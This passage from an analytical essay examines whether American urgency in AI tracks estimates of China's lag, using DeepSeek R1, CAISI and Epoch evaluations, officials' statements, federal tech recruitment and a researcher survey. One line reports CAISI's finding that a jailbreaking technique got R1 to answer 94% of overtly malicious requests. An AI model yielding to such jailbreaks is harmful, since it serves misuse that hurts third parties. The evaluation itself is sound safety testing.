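Investors were mostly worried about profits. They had bid up Nvidia's shares because they believed leading AI would always need enormous numbers of its best chips, and DeepSeek's costs seemed to contradict this. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Meyer (2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*) that investors were betting on fast followers. If a company can copy the leaders cheaply and keep much of the gain, spending ten times as much to be first isn't worth it. The fall in energy shares fits this explanation, since fewer data centres would need less electricity. A model as cheap as R1 from an unknown company in Texas would probably have caused a similar sell-off.

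Even Khosla's post, the most hostile of these reactions, described an attack on American companies' profits. Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik sounds like national alarm, but he also agreed with Trump that cheaper AI was good. On January 31 Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm, published *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), which presents Sputnik as the shock that began decades of American dominance in science and engineering. Someone can invoke a rival's success because it is useful, as I. I. Rabi did in 1957.

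Among officials, Sacks made the clearest appeal to national rivalry. But Trump had rescinded Biden's order hours after returning to office on January 20, a week before the alarm over R1, so R1 was a new argument for a decision already made. Sacks's comparison with China was also wrong in one respect, since Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. The Stargate project, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, also came before the sell-off.

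Trump seemed less worried than the phrase "wake-up call" suggests. When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). House Speaker Mike Johnson, by contrast, attacked China over AI on January 27, the same day Trump called DeepSeek's work positive (Axios, 2025, *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"*). National security officials had not yet commented, but Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Meyer they would certainly be less pleased than people interested in the technology.

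The best-documented response by engineers was at Meta. *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) summarises a report in The Information, based on anonymous employees' accounts, that Meta had set up four teams in response to DeepSeek. Two were to work out how DeepSeek had made its model cheaper to train and run, so that Meta could do the same with its own model, Llama. A third was to find out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth was to consider redesigning Llama to be more like DeepSeek's model. Meta's director of AI infrastructure had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might outperform even the next version of Llama.

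This urgent work was a response to a Chinese model, but its purpose was to improve a commercial product. Meta's management presumably also chose who worked on it, so we can learn little from the war rooms about how the engineers felt. A Meta spokesperson said that the company regularly evaluated all competing models. On January 29 The New York Times (2025) even reported that Meta's engineers saw DeepSeek's apparent breakthrough as a vindication. Meta had long released the weights of its own models, and DeepSeek's success seemed to support that approach.

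Altman's reply also treats DeepSeek as a business competitor, so his decision to bring releases forward need not mean that he feared China. Separating the two motives would require checking whether OpenAI sped up more for DeepSeek than for an equally strong model from Google.

Most other researchers seem to have treated R1 as useful science. Later that year, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quoted a researcher who thought almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. People could also read R1's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI showed at most a summary of o1's. The blog Second Thoughts noted in *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* that people found the reasoning fascinating and sometimes got more from it than from the answer. Researchers may have worried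 privately about China, but those who left a record that week mostly wrote about methods.

### The first corrections

Much of the alarm came from comparing unlike costs. The BBC, for example, reported that DeepSeek's latest model cost $5.6 million and compared this with the $5 billion OpenAI had spent in a year. The $5.6 million was for one training run of V3, while the $5 billion was for running an entire company. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, complained that public discussion of R1 often confused V3's training with the reinforcement learning that came after it.

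Fortune cited estimates that R1 had cost 3% to 5% as much to develop as OpenAI's newest reasoning model. These estimates may have been based on selling prices rather than development costs. According to S&P Global, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, which was 3.7% of the $60 OpenAI charged for o1's. Prices also depend on profit margins and on how efficiently a company runs its models, so they don't show what either model cost to develop.

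PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that by January 28, the day after the sell-off, Bank of America had called the training figure "misleading" because it excluded research and experiments. DeepSeek had disclosed that exclusion in its V3 report a month earlier, so the bank's criticism applied more to the news coverage than to DeepSeek.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the most detailed early correction, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, on January 29. He considered V3 the real innovation and R1 less interesting as engineering, because R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He took DeepSeek's training cost at face value and compared it with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier and was still better on many tests.

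Amodei then asked how cheap V3 should have been if AI had simply continued to improve at its usual rate. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the leading American models, which he treated as a further factor of two:

4 × 2 = 8

So a model like V3 would normally cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million (my illustrative figure, not Amodei's), V3 cost a little under a fifth as much, which is more than the eighth expected from the trend. Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend at best, and that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, at a considerably lower cost.

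He also said R1 had caught up with o1 so quickly because companies had only recently begun using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Spending on it was still so low that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a short time several companies could make good reasoning models. Amodei expected this to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on reinforcement learning.

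Despite these reassuring arguments, Amodei wrote that export controls were now "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China could get them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might gain the upper hand by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies might take a long-lasting lead. He argued that DeepSeek's efficiency would not remove the need for chips, because companies spend the savings on training better models.

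It seems odd that a model on the expected trend could make chip controls more important within a week. The best defence is that what mattered was that a Chinese company had built it. Amodei stressed that no Chinese company had previously been the first to demonstrate an expected fall in costs. If China's engineers are as good as America's, chips are one of the few advantages left, and restricting them matters more. But Amodei had argued for stronger controls a few weeks before R1, and his company competes with DeepSeek. He could therefore have written the same essay whether he had learned something about Chinese talent or had already made up his mind.

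Others questioned whether the controls were working at all, and some commentators thought they had only forced Chinese companies to innovate. Bresnick replied that the controls had so far cut China's capacity for training AI by just 10% to 15%, and might need another year or two to have a serious effect. According to Trager, DeepSeek itself had said access to chips was its main bottleneck.

On January 31 the research firm SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues. The firm estimated that DeepSeek had spent $1.6 billion on hardware and had about 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*. The training run for V3 would then have used about 4% of the company's chips for less than two months. This doesn't contradict the $5.6 million figure, because a company can own many chips and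 still train a particular model cheaply.

Amodei also mentioned 50,000 chips, which he valued at about $1 billion. But he cited SemiAnalysis for the make-up of DeepSeek's stock, so his figure shouldn't count as separate confirmation. If the figure was correct, DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as a major American AI company. The stock was a mixture of H800s, H100s, which China could not legally buy, and the weaker H20s, which were still legal. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls.

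### What an informed researcher should have concluded

Researchers who had followed DeepSeek closely learned less from R1 than investors did. Patel and colleagues wrote that the news was not really new to close observers, and the Internet Governance Project likewise said that R1 had not surprised people who followed the field. Both made this claim in hindsight, so the V3 report, which dates from December, is better evidence. It gave the training cost and mentioned that DeepSeek had improved V3 with reasoning taken from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models", so anyone who had read it knew that DeepSeek already had a reasoning model.

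If Amodei's calculation is right, V3's cost need not have changed an informed estimate much. But the calculation depends heavily on how fast costs normally fall. Amodei guessed fourfold a year, while a paper by his team in 2020 had estimated 1.68-fold from better algorithms alone. At that slower rate, V3 should have cost about 30% as much as the older American models. Again assuming $30 million for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, V3 was three or four months behind the trend at the faster rate, but nearly a year ahead of it at the slower one. Amodei had good reasons to prefer the faster rate, because the older estimate left out improvements in hardware and progress had probably sped up. Still, a researcher without access to American companies' training costs could reasonably have been more surprised than Amodei.

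R1 was better evidence of the gap in reasoning. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. In mathematics, R1 matched the December 17 version of o1, a lag of about five weeks. But o1 was still better at factual questions and code editing, and Amodei put the underlying V3 at 7 to 10 months behind, so the five-week figure doesn't apply to AI generally. Release dates can also understate the lag, because a company may finish a model long before releasing it. Someone who had assumed that China would need most of a year to reproduce o1 should have cut that estimate by several months, while expecting the gap to widen again if chips became more important.

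R1 should have changed researchers' estimates of China's lag more than their estimates of the probability that China would reach a decisive technology first. It showed that DeepSeek could quickly reproduce something once OpenAI had shown that it was possible. Both a future leader and a strong follower that never takes the lead could do this. Suppose a researcher had put the probability at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and thought a release like R1 was 1.5 times as likely if China was going to get there first as if it was not. The new odds would be 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. If R1 was three times as likely, the odds would be 3 to 9, or 25%. The lower figure seems more reasonable for someone who had already read about V3.

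On the 0-to-10 scale used earlier for perceived threat, a rise from 10% to 14% is about 0.4 points. With b at 0.5, urgency would rise by only 0.2 points, compared with 2 points in the invented example where the first alarm doubled the perceived threat. A well-informed researcher strongly motivated by fear of China might therefore have shown almost no change in January 2025, so the lack of visible panic among researchers that week is weak evidence against threat-based motivation.

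R1 was more surprising for what it showed about AI itself. Guo and colleagues showed that a good base model, a supply of checkable questions and a program to mark the answers were enough to produce much of o1's ability. Until then, outsiders could suppose that o1 depended on secret methods or on large collections of human-written reasoning. The team also released the resulting model for free. That was a reason for urgency whichever country DeepSeek came from.

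## February 2025 to January 2026: new estimates of the gap and what leaders said

For about six months after the alarm over R1, published figures suggested that China was still catching up. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, put the score gap between American and Chinese systems at 2%, down from 9% thirteen months earlier. Alper reported for Reuters that in June 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told a conference in Washington that China was perhaps three to six months behind. "It's a very close race," he said. Estimates from that autumn and winter were more favorable to the United States.

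### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American and Chinese models for the US government. On September 30, 2025, NIST published CAISI's results on DeepSeek in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, a May update of R1, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

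The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. Its advantage was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less to use, though DeepSeek's low costs had caused much of the alarm in January.

CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones. With a common jailbreaking technique (a way to bypass a model's safeguards), the May version of R1 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This doesn't affect the lag, since a model with weak safeguards can still be close to the frontier.

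Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI tested it the same month. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published on December 12, the centre judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Best American model tested | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
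| Cybench (security exercises) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 86.9 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

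Kimi trailed the best American model by margins ranging from 33.5 points on Cybench to less than one point on MMLU-Pro, but it outscored every American model in the comparison on SMT 2025. CAISI did not convert these gaps into months, but the release dates allow a rough estimate. Opus 4, which Anthropic released on May 22, scored 46.9 on Cybench, so an American model had passed Kimi's level on that benchmark at least five and a half months before Kimi came out. A reader could therefore have taken the same evaluation as evidence of parity or of a lag of about half a year or more, depending on the benchmark.

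The comparison was also out of date when CAISI published it. GPT-5 came out in August, and by December 12 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released stronger models.

The results also depend on who runs the test. CAISI measured 25.4% for the original R1 on SWE-Bench Verified, whereas DeepSeek had reported 49.2%. Scores on this test depend heavily on the tools and instructions that testers give a model, so CAISI and DeepSeek may both have reported their results honestly.

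### Epoch's estimate in months

Epoch AI calculated the lag directly, using data up to mid-December 2025. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the score of the best Chinese model so far and counted back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Every model at the frontier during that period was American.

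The 14-month lag came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Under Epoch's rule, the lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. When the data ended, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old.

The seven-month average covers three years, so the scores of individual models are a better guide to whether China gained or lost ground in 2025. In late July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3 on the ECI, about two points below Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released that month. In November Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1. The gap between leading Chinese and American models had grown to almost nine points in four months. Unlike the November gap, the July gap was within the margins of error.

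CAISI's September result may overstate how far behind China was, because CAISI had not tested Qwen3 for that comparison. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 138.5 on Epoch's ECI, nearly seven points below Qwen3, so DeepSeek was probably further behind than China as a whole.

In October, Epoch AI had estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average. That figure covered open-weight models from any country, so the seven-month estimate for China in the winter did not mean that China had suddenly fallen back. Readers might have thought it did, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

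### What the government and OpenAI wrote in the same months

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national plan for AI. According to Just Security, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the many organisations that replied. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote in the company's reply on March 13 that R1's reasoning was "at best on par" with several American models. But he added that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide" and "narrowing".

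Lehane then listed China's advantages. One was that American states were passing their own AI laws, which would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Another was that Chinese companies could train on copyrighted material regardless of the law. So OpenAI asked Washington to shield companies from state laws and to protect their ability to train on copyrighted works. It also asked for export controls that would keep China out while opening other markets, and for more data centres and power plants.

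R1's strength can't have been the only reason for these requests. Lehane acknowledged that the proposals came from an economic blueprint OpenAI had already published, except for the copyright proposal, which updated it. DeepSeek gave the company a new argument for them, as it had for Sacks in January.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) declares in its first sentence that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It compares this with the space race and calls it imperative to win. The introduction neither names China nor estimates how close any rival is. Later, the plan describes America as the current world leader in models, computing hardware and data-centre construction. The administration apparently saw no tension between leading the race and treating it as urgent, and there need not be one, since leaders can be overtaken.

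The plan also instructed CAISI to assess American and foreign models and to look for back doors in the foreign ones. In March, Lehane had proposed a government body with similar tasks. Other people may have had the same idea, but the alarm early in the year probably helped lead to the tests that produced the reassuring results in September.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced those results, saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI had also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. A weak but widely used Chinese model is a different threat from a strong one that could overtake America's, but leaders can cite either to call for American leadership.

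OpenAI's next letter, of October 27, showed a similar change. Lehane (2025) told the White House that the United States "currently leads the world" in developing AI, and no longer described its lead in models as narrowing. He now warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. OpenAI asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, with tax credits for manufacturers, faster permits and a strategic reserve of raw materials. The company was planning 10 gigawatts of data centres, so cheap and plentiful electricity would help it whether or not China was a threat.

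On November 24 Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training scientific models and automating research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to demonstrate a working version of the platform on one of them. Trump wrote that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

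The Manhattan Project had a named enemy, Germany, and Joseph Rotblat could leave when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. The Genesis order does not name China or any other rival, so news about a rival could not show that the order's purpose had lapsed.

The July plan and the November order open in almost the same way, yet by Epoch's figures the American lead over the best Chinese models was much larger in November than at the end of July. Officials could not have consulted those figures in July, because Epoch assembled the data later, but they had CAISI's September results before Trump signed the order. Two documents from one administration will share some language, so the repetition is only modest evidence that the administration's race narrative was fixed.

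### The same speakers over time

Sacks's statements are documented more fully than any other individual speaker's. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reports that, after his June estimate, the White House clarified that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) covers an October interview, and Shortform (2026) summarises a podcast from January 2026.

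The January 2026 entries below for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei come from the World Economic Forum in Davos, as reported by Siegler and by Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, appears in PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* and in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). OpenAI's two letters stand in for Sam Altman's position, although he did not sign them.

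| Speaker | Date | On the gap | Request or emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | 2021 | China's progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times the Pentagon's AI spending |
| Amodei | January 2025 | DeepSeek close to American models 7 to 10 months older | Stronger export controls |
| Amodei | January 2026 | No new figure | Compared AI chips to nuclear weapons |
| Altman | January 2025 | R1 impressive for its price | Promised better models, some of them sooner |
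| OpenAI | March 2025 | Lead "not wide and is narrowing" | Relief from state laws, use of copyrighted works |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | US leads in AI but not in new power capacity | 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year |
| Huang | June and July 2025 | A small gap, a view that Sacks echoed | Praised Trump as America's unique advantage |
| Sacks | January 2025 | Race will be "very competitive" | Defended the repeal of Biden's order |
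| Sacks | June 2025 | Models 3 to 6 months, chips 1 to 2 years | Less regulation |
| Sacks | October 2025 | China the main competitor | Do everything possible to win |
| Sacks | January 2026 | Models 6 months, chips 2 years, chipmaking equipment 5 years | Less pessimism and regulation |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | About 6 months | Called the reaction to DeepSeek an overreaction |

Sacks raised his estimate of the US lead but did not change what he called for. He put the lead in models at three to six months in June 2025 and about six months in January 2026, and his estimate for chips also grew. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports that he also warned in January that the United States could lose because of its own attitudes. Shortform reports that he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese people but only 39% of Americans expected AI to do more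 good than harm. By June 2026, after leaving the White House, he put the lead at six to nine months and still opposed strict regulation. "So really, every month counts," he said, as quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

Sacks has a reasonable defence if this looks like indifference to evidence. In June 2025, CIO Dive reports, he criticised the earlier belief that America's lead was so great that "we could pretty much do whatever we wanted", which implies that a lead of several years might leave room for more rules. If he would accept more rules only with a lead of more than a year, a change from four months to seven would not affect his conclusion. But he has not stated a threshold, so nobody can tell whether a better estimate would ever have changed his demand.

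OpenAI changed its description of the threat and its main request, but the new request was no less urgent. Amodei seems to have kept the same description and request. When he compared chips to nuclear weapons, he argued for export controls at least as strongly as he had a year earlier, before CAISI's and Epoch's results.

Sacks and Amodei also drew opposite policy conclusions from similar estimates of America's lead. According to PC Gamer, Sacks played down the need for tighter rules on American chips, despite fears that smugglers would get them to China. In October he called himself a "China hawk" while defending the administration against people who wanted a harder line.

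The record on Huang is too thin to show a change, and Schmidt's 2021 statement is only a starting point. Huang's interests depended on more than how frightening China looked, since Siegler notes that permission to sell chips there would be a huge boon to Nvidia, which had written its Chinese business down to almost nothing.

### Who became calmer

Hassabis was the least alarmed person in the table. In January 2026, he said of the response to DeepSeek, "I think it was a massive overreaction in the West." He may never have shared the alarm, so the remark shows that he was calm but not that his urgency had fallen.

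News reports gave different impressions of his views. Bloomberg reported that he considered China just months behind, meaning that it had reached the level the US had reached months earlier. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) summarised an interview with him as saying that China would close the gap in months, which is a far more alarming forecast. The same article mentions his doubts about whether Chinese companies could make scientific breakthroughs of their own.

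Others at Davos were more worried. Ynet's *China narrows AI gap as Western tech leaders sound alarm at Davos* (2026) describes Western executives as visibly anxious about how quickly China had caught up. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, said the idea that China was behind was a "fairy tale". Meanwhile, Siegler writes, some people in China were saying that China still lagged and that the gap might be growing.

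Alarm faded most clearly among investors. Nvidia's shares recovered most of their losses within a couple of weeks of the January sell-off, stayed somewhat depressed until the summer, and later rose enough to make Nvidia the first company worth $5 trillion. But investors relaxed when it became clear that companies would keep buying chips, so the recovery isn't evidence that they thought China was further behind.

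### How good news affected the demands

None of the leaders in the table used the larger American lead as an argument for slowing down. When the news about models improved, Lutnick emphasised dependence on foreign AI, OpenAI electricity, and Sacks American pessimism. Critics could see this as changing the criteria to justify the same urgency. But an honest strategist might do the same, because someone who is ahead in one area should look for weaknesses in others.

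In the earlier relation, perceived threat depends on more than who leads in today's models. If leaders sincerely believed that China's advantage in electricity had become more important, the threat they perceived may not have fallen, so their steady urgency does not prove that b is zero. The steady urgency does count against the simplest version of the first hypothesis, in which demands rise and fall with published estimates of the lag. It is still unclear whether a ratchet or a fixed narrative explains it better, although most of these leaders already spoke of a race before R1.

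A short lead isn't necessarily a reason to hurry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the fall in the gap from 9% to 2% to argue against giving up safety rules for speed. If a rival can catch up within months, a country that drops its rules gains only a brief advantage. OpenAI, by contrast, cited the narrowing lead when it asked for relief from state laws. The disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months matters, and better measurements of the gap cannot settle that.

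### From leaders to researchers

These statements are weak evidence of what the people who build AI think. Lehane was answering a government that had already declared dominance its goal, and his March letter opens by quoting Trump's order on that goal. An argument about beating China was an obvious way to get the government's attention. Huang's compliment to Trump also had a political use, since the White House quoted it in a press release praising the Action Plan.

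Google's message changed with its audience. In its reply to the same consultation, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the company described a global AI competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Ten months later, the head of its AI laboratory said in Davos that the West had overreacted. Both statements could be sincere, but a researcher who used only one would misjudge how alarmed Google was, and neither shows what its engineers thought.

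RAND's spring 2025 survey of the American public is also direct evidence that concern about China does not simply follow knowledge of AI. After allowing for sex, education and age, people who considered themselves more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, but were neither more nor less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that the worry came from broader views of China. The result applies only loosely to researchers, because being familiar with ChatGPT is different from knowing how far behind Qwen3 is. Still, it makes it risky to assume that understanding the technology better leads experts to share their leaders' fear.

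Leaders can still make researchers' work more urgent without changing their views. An executive who brings a release forward because of DeepSeek gives the engineers a tighter deadline, whatever they think about China. The Genesis order likewise gave the Department of Energy tighter deadlines. A researcher who works late to meet such a deadline may be responding to an employer's fear or commercial interests rather than their own.

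## 2025 to March 2026: how AI researchers responded when the state sought their help

Between June 2025 and March 2026, the US government asked people in the technology industry to become part-time Army officers, take federal jobs, and let the military use their companies' AI models for any lawful purpose. These people's decisions are better evidence of motive than their leaders' statements. Estimates published in the autumn and winter put China further behind than those published in the summer, so if researchers' urgency followed the estimates, they should have become less willing to serve.

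### Executives in uniform

The Army began with executives, swearing in four as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve on June 13, 2025. They joined a new unit called Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* describes them as part-time senior advisers who would help the Army adopt new technology and become "leaner, smarter, and more lethal". The four were Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who was formerly OpenAI's chief research officer and the closest of the four to an AI researcher.

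Bosworth wrote that he had accepted because he was "deeply invested in helping advance American technological innovation", according to Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels*. A second group of three joined a year later, and the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) quotes their reasons. Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare hoped to help the Army keep a strategic advantage. Sam Pullara, an investor whose father had served, wanted to work on its hardest technical problems. Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research lab, said people with relevant experience had a duty to serve as warfare changed. None of them mentioned China, though Knecht may well have had it in mind, since a strategic advantage implies a rival.

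In October 2024, three months before R1, Sankar published an essay describing a "state of undeclared emergency" in which the threat from China required the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster (recounted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026)). Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he was still warning that the United States could no longer deter future wars and arguing that AI companies should work with the Pentagon. His alarm predated DeepSeek's success and outlasted the reassuring estimates that followed, which fits a fixed race narrative better than a response to news.

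The first four were all multimillionaires, so they can't have joined for the Army pay, but they might have joined for business reasons. Palantir and OpenAI were already defence contractors, and Meta had announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to make headsets for soldiers. The Blaze traces the detachment to a military initiative from 2024, so it wasn't a reaction to R1. The Army selected only seven people, which is too few to tell us much about the industry, and when it announced the second group it did not say how many people had applied.

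### The US Tech Force

A much larger appeal followed in December 2025, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the US Tech Force, a program to place 1,000 technologists in government departments for two years. The announcement presents leadership in AI as the most important national challenge of this generation and quotes a White House official who wanted recruits to "defend our global edge", but it doesn't name China. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, asked people to help their country lead, and in the same statement promised "powerful career opportunities" in government and private companies. Officials may have thought everyone already knew who the rival was. They may also have judged that good jobs would attract more young engineers than warnings about a rival would.

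The Blaze reported at least 25,000 applications to Tech Force in about a week, or 25 for each place. In January, the administration extended the deadline by more than two weeks, citing "tremendous interest", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026).

These applications arrived within weeks of CAISI's finding that the best Chinese model still trailed the American ones. That seems to count against the idea that people volunteer when China is catching up, but nobody ran the same campaign in January 2025, when DeepSeek was front-page news, so we can't tell whether more or fewer people would have applied then.

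Pay is the most obvious other explanation. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), Tech Force recruits earn between $150,000 and $200,000, whereas the US Digital Corps, an older federal programme for people starting their careers, paid $86,000 in Washington. Sending in a résumé also takes little conviction. Kupor's total covers everyone who applied, and the jobs were mostly early-career ones in software and data engineering, which someone training frontier models at OpenAI would have had little reason to want.

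Hiring was slow. Agencies received their first lists of candidates only in March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). By May the programme had hired between 180 and 200 people, of whom 10 had started work. By November it had about 500 engineers, half the original goal, FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported. The government had received 25,000 applications, so a lack of volunteers can't explain the shortfall. Kupor blamed a cumbersome hiring process and agencies that were not used to choosing from a central list.

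The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* gives figures for two earlier programmes, both from the Biden administration and therefore before R1.

| Programme | Period | People recruited |
|---|---|---|
| AI Talent Surge | October 2023 to October 2024 | about 250 |
| US Digital Corps | 2024 cohort | 70 |
| Detachment 201 | June 2025 and June 2026 | 7 |
| Tech Force | December 2025 to November 2026 | about 500 |

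Tech Force recruited about twice as many people in eleven months as the AI Talent Surge had in a year. But it also had a much higher target and help from about 40 companies, which train the recruits and lend managers. The higher number is therefore poor evidence that technologists had become more eager to serve.

Meanwhile, Nextgov/FCW reports that the administration pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of federal jobs in 2025, about 40 times as many as Tech Force had recruited by November 2026. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that the government was short of technical talent in an emergency, although many of these workers presumably maintained ordinary computer systems, and losing them may not have affected the contest with China.

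The work often had little to do with an AI race. Kupor planned to have some recruits search for fraud in federal employees' health insurance, for example. Applications to the Genesis Mission and CAISI would be a closer test of researchers' urgency, because they need people who understand scientific computing or frontier models. Tech Force places recruits in the departments that run them, Energy and Commerce, but the totals above combine all agencies. Applications to CAISI would be especially informative because its staff measure how far behind China is, so a surge after a strong Chinese release would be hard to explain by pay.

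### What researchers said they worried about

Applicants already like the idea of government work, but a survey can also include people who would never apply. O'Donovan and colleagues published one in March 2026, during the dispute described below, though the respondents answered before R1 was released.

The team wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. Respondents listed 92 countries, with 25% working in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. Their main worries about AI were very mixed:

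| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, such as using AI incorrectly | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Control by a few dominant companies or people | 3.9% |
| Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

Only a quarter of the sample worked in the United States, where fear of China might be most common. That would be roughly 930 of the people who answered the question. Even if all seven who named geopolitics worked there, they would be less than 1% of that group.

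Those seven may not have feared losing to China either. The team's category covers both competition and conflict between countries, and the example answer is from someone who feared "a new cold war-era" with many conflicts. That person saw the rivalry itself as the danger, so an appeal to beat China would probably have worried them more without making them more willing to help.

The survey question most relevant to state service was about how government funding for AI should change. Respondents were keen on funding for healthcare and education, and much less keen on funding for military AI. This is an imprecise measure of willingness to serve, because people can think military research is useful but already well funded. Most respondents were also thinking of a government other than the American one. Still, the result is consistent with American surveys from before 2025, in which AI professionals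 preferred disaster relief projects to battlefield ones.

About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and they were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This is only a correlation, and enthusiasm for AI could explain both opinions. But it suggests that researchers could feel great urgency for reasons unrelated to China or any other country.

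### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government can also obtain researchers' work by buying their employers' products. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more than $5.8 billion that the Defense Department had set aside for nine AI companies in one fiscal year. Anthropic's Claude was the first model that the military integrated into its most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

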